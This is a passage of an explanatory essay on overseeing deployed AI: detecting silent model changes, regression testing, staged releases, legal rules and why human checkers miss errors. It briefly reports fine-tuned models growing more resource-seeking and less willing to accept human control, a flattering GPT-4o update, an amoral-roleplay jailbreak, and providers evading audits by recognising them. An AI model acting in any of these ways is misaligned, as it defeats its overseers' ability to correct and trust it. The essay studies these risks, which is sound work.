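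The study is good evidence that GPT-4 changed, but not that it got worse overall. Zou himself said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

### Silent changes

Chen and colleagues knew that the versions differed because OpenAI had labelled them. But a provider can also change a model without changing its name. For example, it might compress the model's weights to save money without telling anyone. Most businesses cannot inspect the weights, because they reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text and receive replies.

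Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model. The auditor collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the API. She also collects a reference set, either from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. A program then compares pairs of replies to the same prompt, counts the positions where both have the same token, and calculates a distance:

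distance = average matches within the reference set + average matches within the API set − 2 × average matches between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, replies match as often between the sets as within them, and the distance is close to zero. If replies match in 20 of 50 positions within each set but in only 17 between them, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 17) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this distance, the program repeatedly shuffles the replies between the sets and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

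In simulations, the test detected compressed or otherwise altered models with a median success rate of 77 per cent. In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models (an endpoint is one model offered by one provider). They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. The researchers showed no provider the results before publication.

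An occasional audit can miss a short-lived change, so later researchers developed tests cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and record the model's probabilities for possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests a change. Over more than four months, the team monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply.

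That method costs about 14 cents a year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23 per cent of the endpoints the team could reach return the probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text. It uses prompts where two first tokens are tied for most likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

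Researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One of these changes occurred because Together AI began redirecting requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion on 29 January 2026. The company listed the switch in its changelog, but a customer who didn't read it could have kept using the old name without knowing that the model had changed.

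These tests show that something has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. New chips or server software can also alter a model's output. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, points out that honest providers adjust settings such as how random replies are. An auditor who allows for only one correct setting will therefore raise false alarms.

Passing a test does not prove that a provider is honest either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that model equality testing covers only the prompts in the sample. A dishonest provider might also recognise an audit and send those requests to the genuine model. To make audits harder to recognise, Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed a test that avoids recognisable patterns of requests in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). An audit of the API may also reveal little about a chatbot that uses the same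 model. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that the same OpenAI model behaved very differently through the API and in ChatGPT.

### How many questions does a test need?

A developer can check whether an update did harm by running a paired regression test, which gives the old and new versions the same questions and counts how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed.

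Suppose an update lowers accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent. The developer wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when nothing has changed (5 per cent significance) and detects the real fall 80 per cent of the time (80 per cent power). Standard tables give the values 1.96 and 0.84 for these choices, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. If each version answers its own random set of questions, with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the number of questions for each version is:

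n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 2,900

If both versions answer the same questions, only the flips matter. Let b be the share of all questions with a negative flip (6 per cent) and c the share with a positive flip (3 per cent):

n = 7.85 × [(b + c) − (b − c)²] ÷ (b − c)²

n = 7.85 × (0.09 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 780

Testing the old and new versions on the same questions helps less when an update changes more answers. If 12 per cent of answers change from right to wrong and 9 per cent from wrong to right, accuracy falls by the same three points, but the developer needs about 1,800 questions to detect the drop.

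Many tests are much smaller than this. HumanEval, a coding test used in Sheng and Lu's study of flips, has only 164 problems. If 6 per cent of answers flipped from right to wrong and 3 per cent from wrong to right, a test of that size would detect the net fall in accuracy about one time in four. A result of "no significant change" on such a test is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe.

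In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends that testers state how large a change they could have missed. He also recommends comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, to measure how much of an apparent change is noise. Chen and colleagues made a similar check by asking each of two versions of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. Between the two runs, 2.8 per cent of answers differed for the March version and 7.0 per cent for the June version. Between the March and June versions, 27 per cent differed, far more than chance alone would explain.

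Noise matters even more for a single question. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) uses the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, which divides a change by its measurement error. A change counts as reliable if the result is above 1.96. If the old version answers a question correctly 9 times out of 10 and the new one 6 times out of 10, the index is only about 1.7. With 18 and 12 correct answers out of 20, it is 2.3. A developer who checks 1,000 questions this way should still expect about 50 false alarms.

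An average can also hide a change in one area. Kaplan fine-tuned two small models on harmful medical advice. In an early run, their overall score on seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although they were clearly more inclined to seek resources for themselves and less willing to accept human control.

One of the models could reason before answering. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90 per cent of its training examples were harmful. When Kaplan turned reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. A developer who tests only the default setting could therefore approve a model that misbehaves once a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Kaplan damaged these models on purpose, so his study does not show how often ordinary updates have this effect.

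### Releasing a change in stages

Because no set of test questions covers everything users do, developers also limit how many people a bad update can reach. In a gradual release, perhaps 1 per cent of users get the new version, then 10 per cent, then everyone. During a soak period, developers hold the release at one stage for a fixed time so that slow or unusual faults have a chance to appear. They monitor errors and complaints throughout and can roll back to the old version.

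| Method | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|
| Paired regression test | Faults in situations outside the test, such as a session resumed after a break |
| Gradual release | Rare faults, and faults that users like |
| Soak period | Faults that need more users or more time |
| Monitoring | Wrong answers that nobody recognises |
| Rollback | Finds no faults, and cannot undo decisions that people have already made |

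Rare faults are hard to catch in a small trial. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and an update spoils one in 10,000, or about ten a day after full release. A three-day trial with 1 per cent of users covers 3,000 conversations, and there is only about a 26 per cent chance that any of them is affected. If the developer instead runs the trial with 10 per cent of users for a week, it can expect about seven affected conversations, though someone still has to recognise them as faulty.

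Longer testing would not have caught every problem in the documented cases. Users in the A/B test of the flattering version of GPT-4o seemed to like it, so a longer test that used the same ratings could have given the same result. A soak period is better suited to faults like Claude Code's memory bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic has since promised soak periods for any change that might make the model less capable.

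It also reran its automated code review on the change that caused the memory bug. A reviewer based on Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but one based on Opus 4.6 did not. The engineers already knew the change contained a bug, so this test does not show how many false alarms such a reviewer would raise in daily use.

Developers can roll back an update only if they have kept the old version working. A rollback is itself an update, and can do harm if people or other software have already adapted to the new version. OpenAI took about a day to withdraw the GPT-4o update, partly to avoid creating new problems.

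### Version names and notices

Many developers offer *version pinning*, which lets customers decide when to switch to a new version of a model. A customer who requests a model by a dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, keeps getting that version. A name without a date may start pointing to a newer version at any time. Kaplan describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues used an undated name to test ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed between the tests.

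Pinning a version only postpones an update, because developers eventually retire old versions. In 2023, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, OpenAI kept dated versions for just a few months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit of four models. By the second round, only one was still available under the same name.

A model whose name includes a date can still change in behaviour, because the provider can change the hardware and software that run it, as Anthropic's faults of August 2025 showed. People who use a chatbot directly often have less choice of model version than businesses do, as when GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT.

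A notice helps only if it reaches the people who rely on the system and tells them what to do differently. In the invented emergency department, a message telling the hospital's managers that the new version was "more accurate" would have been true but of no use to the nurses. The nurses needed to know that the new version missed some elderly patients who had an infection but no fever, and whom the old version had flagged. The developer could have told them this only if it had run both versions on the same patients and checked which kinds of patient got different results.

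The developer would also need to tell the hospital's engineers about any change in how the model calculates its scores, because their software may correct for an old error. If the developer later discovers a fault, it should tell the hospital which scores were affected so that doctors can re-examine the patients concerned.

### Legal rules on updates

US law normally requires a medical device manufacturer to apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to a device. That would be slow for a model that its developer retrains often, so since the end of 2022 the law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without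 a new application.

The FDA can also require such a plan to include labelling for users and a duty to notify people if the device does not work as intended. If the emergency department's tool had such a plan, the update would pass a rule that the tool must flag at least 85 per cent of adults who collapse, but it might fail a rule that set a separate minimum for elderly patients.

The European Union's AI Act defines a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, a provider that makes such a change will need a new assessment. A customer who makes one will take on the provider's legal duties.

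Under both sets of rules, a provider can avoid a new review by planning a change in advance, so the quality of the original plan is very important. Neither set specifically requires the provider to report which answers were correct before an update and wrong after it. Most of the chatbot updates in the previous section would fall outside both sets of rules, because the products were neither medical devices nor high-risk systems.

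### The case against freezing models

A customer who keeps an old version of a model to avoid the risks of an update also keeps that version's known faults. Chen and colleagues tried to get round GPT-4's safety training with a jailbreak, a prompt that asked it to play an amoral chatbot in a story. The March version answered 78 per cent of 100 questions that it should have refused, and the June version answered 31 per cent. A company that stayed with the March version to protect its software from formatting changes would also have kept the weaker defence against this jailbreak.

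However, newer versions are not always safer. Chen and colleagues also put the same questions to GPT-3.5 without the jailbreak, and the share it answered rose from 2 per cent in March to 8 per cent in June.

Ideally, a developer would repair security holes without changing anything else, but this is difficult when the repair changes the weights. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming examples and found that their test could usually detect the change even in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A repair to the product layer, such as a filter that blocks a known attack, leaves the weights unchanged, but a filter protects only against attacks it recognises.

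A customer can also run both versions side by side for a time, act on the old one's answers, and study the cases where they disagree. This works best when disagreements are common. At a hospital where 1 per cent of 3,000 monthly emergency arrivals collapse, the new version of the invented tool would miss only about one of those patients a month whom the old version flagged. A single hospital could take a year to see the pattern, whereas a developer with past records from many hospitals could find it before release.

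## Why do people assigned to check an AI system miss its errors?

Tests before release miss some faults, so many organisations also assign someone to check a system's outputs while it is in use. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe what this person might achieve, from least to most demanding. She might take over when the system fails (handover), spot and correct wrong outputs (error detection), or combine her judgement with the system's to do better than either would alone (synergy). Gaube and colleagues also warn that human oversight can introduce errors of its own.

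### The work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why checking an automated system is harder than it sounds. Designers often see the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over if it goes wrong.

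Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it decides faster than an operator and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. She can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the company bought the computer to improve on.

Taking over from an automatic system is difficult too. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been watching an automatic plant lacks that knowledge when the alarm sounds. An engineer who has to repair a program that an AI agent wrote is in a similar position.

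Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, so the readings look normal until it is too late. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". But Zhou and colleagues found that language models' wrong answers have become more plausible, which makes their failures less obvious.

Her paper is an argument based on other people's studies of industrial operators, and parts of it fit AI better than others. Unlike an operator controlling a fast physical process, a clerk who approves AI-written letters could, in principle, take as long as each letter needs. But the contradiction in monitoring arises wherever an organisation adopts AI because it outperforms the staff who will check it.

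### Attention and automation bias

Bainbridge, citing experiments from 1950, reports that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log does not solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

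Checking AI outputs usually keeps people busier than that, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But being busy also causes lapses. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly when their other tasks compete for attention. Researchers call this complacency. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

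The same review covers automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A person makes an *error of omission* when she misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and an *error of commission* when she acts on a wrong recommendation. In the invented emergency department, a nurse makes an error of omission if she skips examining the confused old man because the tool gave him a low score. She makes an error of commission if a loose sensor produces a high score for a healthy patient and she moves him ahead of sicker people without looking at him.

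Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards. A hospital can find false alarms by reviewing every alarm, but to find a missed patient it has to check the patients who triggered none. In the earlier example, a tool raised 108 alarms for every 1,000 patients and missed one who collapsed. Staff would have to re-examine the other 892 to find that patient.

### When errors are rare

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A checker who stops 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the correct ones will catch 12 errors, miss 8 and stop 49 correct outputs. About four in five of the 61 outputs she stops are therefore correct.

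The table shows what happens as the system improves, if the checker stays equally good at her job.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | Good outputs stopped | Share of stops that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 43% |
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 80% |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 50 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 50 | 99% |

As the system improves, fewer errors get through, but the checker contributes less and less to keeping them out. She raises nearly as many false alarms as before, because almost all the outputs were already good when the system was worse.

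Whether the check is worthwhile depends on what happens to the outputs she stops. Suppose a colleague decides those 61 cases again. The system was already right in 49 of them, so the colleague must get more than 49 (80 per cent) right to improve on leaving them alone. The last column of the table therefore also gives the accuracy the colleague must exceed, which is about 99 per cent when only one output in 1,000 is wrong.

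If each output is a yes-or-no answer and the checker reverses the ones she doubts, she corrects 12 wrong answers but changes 49 correct ones to wrong, so accuracy falls from 98 per cent to 94.3 per cent. With this checker, reversing answers improves accuracy only if the system is wrong more than about 7.7 per cent of the time.

A stop is easier to justify if it causes only a delay. With 20 errors per 1,000, there are about four needless delays for each error caught, which is acceptable if the error is a wrong drug dose. With one error per 1,000, there are about 83 needless delays for each error caught.

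She probably won't keep catching 60 per cent, either. If she checks 100 outputs a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees an error about once every ten working days. She gets little practice at spotting errors, and every good output gives her another reason to trust the system. She could approve everything unread and be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Her manager would need to review about 20,000 outputs to see how she handled 20 errors.

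A manager could plant known errors among the outputs to keep the checker alert and measure how many she catches. Bainbridge thought that deliberately making a computer fail more often was a mistake, because the operator would stop trusting it. That objection is weaker if the checker knows that some errors are planted, since those errors then give her no reason to distrust the system.

Another checker helps less than it might seem, because two people who read the same convincing answer may well miss the same mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Even if two people each caught 60 per cent of errors independently, and so together caught about 17 of the 20, they would also stop about 96 good outputs.

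Checkers could instead focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong. In Faas, Kerstan and colleagues' *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), experts in psychology and computer science checked how a language model had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, just under 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved marks, or about focusing on borderline cases. Their impressions don't show how many errors each approach would catch.

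Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong reduces false alarms but can let more errors through. Suppose half of the 20 errors fall in an identifiable tenth of the outputs. A checker who looks only at those 100, at her usual rates, catches 6 errors and stops 4 or 5 good outputs, so most of her stops are now justified. But she misses all 10 errors elsewhere. Even if the extra time let her catch every error in her 100, she would still miss those 10, compared with the 8 she missed when checking everything. Selective checking can catch more errors only if checking everything would be so rushed that she caught fewer than half. It also depends on knowing where the errors are, and an update to the system can change that.

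### Doctors who received wrong advice

Medicine has some of the best experiments on checking because researchers can deliberately give doctors wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard reporting scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

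| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Accuracy with wrong suggestions was compared with accuracy with correct ones, not with accuracy without any suggestion, so some of the difference may be the benefit of a correct suggestion. The radiologists also rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have got 70 per cent right. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists would have got about 62 per cent right and the very experienced about 71.

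Doctors also follow bad advice they are free to ignore. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

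Doctors offered unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty ones averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The advice was wrong in only half the cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the others, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases it affected. The effect on doctors who read it was probably larger, because, according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT.

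The result fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But every doctor in the trial had 20 hours of training, so although the training did not fully protect them, it may still have helped. Half of the cases had faulty advice, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, although the doctors had only six cases in which to notice the high error rate. Conditions on a ward could make the problem worse. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, mentions long shifts and reduced vigilance as possible reasons for accepting AI advice uncritically, and a 75-minute session with written cases is unlikely to reproduce them.

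The trial also did not include doctors working without AI, so it cannot show whether faulty advice was worse than no advice. In a simulation with 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below its baseline, which suggests that faulty advice can be worse than none. Correct recommendations reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, but this presumably refers to the odds, because a probability above 10 per cent cannot rise tenfold.

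Some published figures on automation bias are weaker evidence about the value of AI advice than they appear. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance, but this percentage does not show whether the assistance increased or reduced the total number of errors. If the clinicians had made 100 errors alone and 60 with the AI, about 27 of the 60 would be due to automation bias, even though the AI had reduced the total by 40.

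Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own opinion, especially when the model's explanation came first. Requiring doctors to record their own diagnosis first (a "cognitive forcing function") could help, but the hospital would lose most of the time it hoped to save.

### When the check lowers accuracy

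If people follow an AI system's wrong advice and reject its right advice, an organisation might get better results by using the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence for this. It combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

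Results from different tasks can be compared using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. A g of 0.5 means that one average is half a standard deviation above the other. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

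The average combines results that differ greatly depending on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one research team, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

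| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their suggested explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. In the hotel review task, if the mistakes of the people and the AI were unrelated, the two would disagree about roughly 48 per cent of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about 69 per cent of those disagreements. Someone who couldn't tell which was right would then do best to accept the AI's answer every time.

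Combining people and AI also seemed to work better for creating things, such as texts or images, than for choosing between fixed options. The combination did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions (g = −0.27) and slightly better on creative tasks (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks, based on only 34 results, was not. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative tasks people can supply the idea and leave routine parts to the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence made no significant difference.

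The results varied greatly between experiments. The comparison is also demanding, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the person or the AI had been better, while an organisation has to choose in advance. But AI has improved a lot since June 2023, so there are probably more tasks now where it outperforms the people who check it.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with access scored 76 per cent and the others 74, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it. These doctors seem to have made too little use of good advice, the opposite problem from those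 in Pakistan, but in both trials doctors had trouble telling good advice from bad.

This does not show that a hospital can do without doctors. The patients were fictional, and their case descriptions already included the relevant facts and examination findings. The trial by Bean and colleagues showed how much can go wrong when a model has to get those facts from a patient. Later evidence is also somewhat more favourable to doctors working with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised trial in which doctors with GPT-4 did modestly better on patient care tasks, and other work suggesting that gains may be larger when doctors have training or a workflow designed for collaboration.

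A checker lowers accuracy when she is wrong in most of the cases where she overrules the system. She can raise accuracy even if the system is better than she is on average. Suppose a tool is correct for 980 of 1,000 patients, while a nurse alone would be correct for 900. If she overrules it only 10 times, because she can see something that is not in the data, and is right 8 of those times, the total rises to 986. She lowers the total only if she overrules the tool in cases where she has no such advantage.

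Even a check that lowers accuracy can reduce harm. The checker who reversed 12 wrong answers and 49 right ones still reduced total harm if each error she removed was more than about four times as harmful as each she introduced. An experiment that counts every mistake equally would record only the loss of accuracy. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a hospital might keep a weak checker on decisions that could kill someone and remove her from routine ones where her overrides only add mistakes.

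### Losing the skill to check

All these calculations treat the checker's ability as fixed, but using the system may reduce it. Bainbridge explains that physical skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, but after years of monitoring, she may overshoot and have to correct, as a beginner does. She also has to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

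Knowledge fades as well, and some people never acquire it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. A radiologist who read thousands of scans before her hospital bought an AI tool can check it against her own experience, but a younger colleague may never have read scans without it. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, so a hospital whose staff stopped gaining that experience could become much worse at catching the tool's errors.

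According to slides published by NASA, automating more of a task helps people more when the system works but causes worse problems when it fails, partly because people have lost track of the situation. The slides propose making the system's workings more visible to the operator. This may help operators keep track of the situation, but it would not restore a skill that has faded.

Such a loss is hard to measure in ordinary practice. If a hospital compared how well its doctors did without AI before and after the tool arrived, changes in patients, workloads or staff could affect the result. Doctors may also use the tool only for some kinds of patient, which could make the cases they handle without it harder or easier than before. A better test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then give both groups the same cases with no AI. Even that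 would take years to show what happens to people who train with the tool from the start.

Bainbridge suggests that operators preserve their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems instead of set responses. The systems that work best may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

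Working without AI has risks too. If a tool is right 98 per cent of the time and a doctor 90 per cent, she will make about four extra mistakes for every 50 real patients she assesses without it. She can practise more safely on old cases with known outcomes, where she can also find out at once whether she was right.

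## What leaves people unable to step in?

A supervisor who spots an error still has to act on it. The nurse in the invented emergency department disagreed with the old man's score but had no way to change it on her screen. Other supervisors have a working brake or stop button but use it too late. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to tell such cases apart.

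### Four conditions for effective oversight

They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A supervisor is effective, they argue, if and only if she meets four conditions:

- She has *causal power*, so she can change what the system does or what happens as a result. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
- She has *epistemic access*, which means she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it.
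- She has *self-control*, so she can decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- She has *fitting intentions*, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

How much power or knowledge a supervisor needs depends on the task. Someone overseeing a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem. But all four conditions must hold at the same time. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

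An organisation can also use the conditions to choose a remedy. The nurse lacked causal power, so more training would not have helped. If Idaho's benefits reviewers wrongly believed they lacked the authority to question a result, telling them they had it could have fixed that problem.

Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that can help or hinder a supervisor. Training is the only one they expect to help with all four conditions. Accountability can help or hinder. A supervisor who must write a report each time she overrules the system may check more carefully or may stop overruling it. The list draws on earlier research and is meant to prompt designers' thinking, so it doesn't show how much each factor matters.

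The paper also defines moral responsibility by the first three conditions. On that view, a company cannot make someone responsible for a system just by naming her its supervisor. People in that position seem to feel similarly. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

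Under this definition, however, an operator who is drunk when an accident happens would not be responsible for failing to prevent it, because she lacks self-control. Most people would still blame her for drinking before work. The obvious fix is to apply the conditions to that earlier decision as well. The best-documented failure of oversight in an automated car shows why such earlier decisions matter.

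### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and video. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the times and speeds in the table below. Each distance is the average speed over an interval multiplied by the interval's duration, rounded to the nearest metre.

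| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did | Distance travelled | Distance left at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 to 5.2 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle | 8 m | 110 m |
| 5.2 to 4.2 | Treated her as an unknown, stationary object | 20 m | 102 m |
| 4.2 to 2.6 | Switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | 32 m | 82 m |
| 2.6 to 1.5 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path | 22 m | 50 m |
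| 1.5 to 1.2 | Treated her as an unknown object and planned to steer round her | 6 m | 28 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking | 19 m | 22 m |
| 0.2 to 0 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | 4 m | 4 m |

These distances are close to the two that the NTSB reports, 107 metres at 5.6 seconds and 74 metres at 3.9 seconds.

The system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, when she was walking steadily across the road.

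According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber's software suppressed braking in an emergency for one second while it checked the hazard, unless the operator took over sooner. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 m/s² or to brake too abruptly. Uber added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently.

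The operator got no signal that the delay had begun. When the delay ended, the car braked firmly only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

Removing the delay alone would probably not have prevented the crash. According to the police, the car could slow by about 9 metres per second every second on that road. From 43 mph (19.3 metres per second), it needed this distance to stop:

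stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 21 m

The car had 22 metres left when the software recognised the emergency, so immediate full braking might just have stopped it in time. But brakes take a moment to reach full force, and Uber had also limited how quickly the system could apply them. Within that limit, the car would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. To avoid her, the car needed to brake harder or detect her sooner.

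If an attentive driver took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would travel about 30 metres before she braked and another 22 metres while braking. She therefore had to notice the danger about 2.7 seconds before impact. NTSB investigators found that nothing blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force.

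The operator looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after the car had hit the woman. Even an alert at the start of the one-second delay would probably have come too late for the operator. To give her enough time, it would have had to sound while the software still placed the woman outside the car's path.

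She told investigators she had been attending to the tablet used to record events on the drive, but according to its data she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Her personal phone account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads.

### Which condition failed in Tempe?

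The brakes and steering worked, so the operator had causal power until the last moments. But she did not know of the danger, because she was not looking at the road and the car did not warn her in time.

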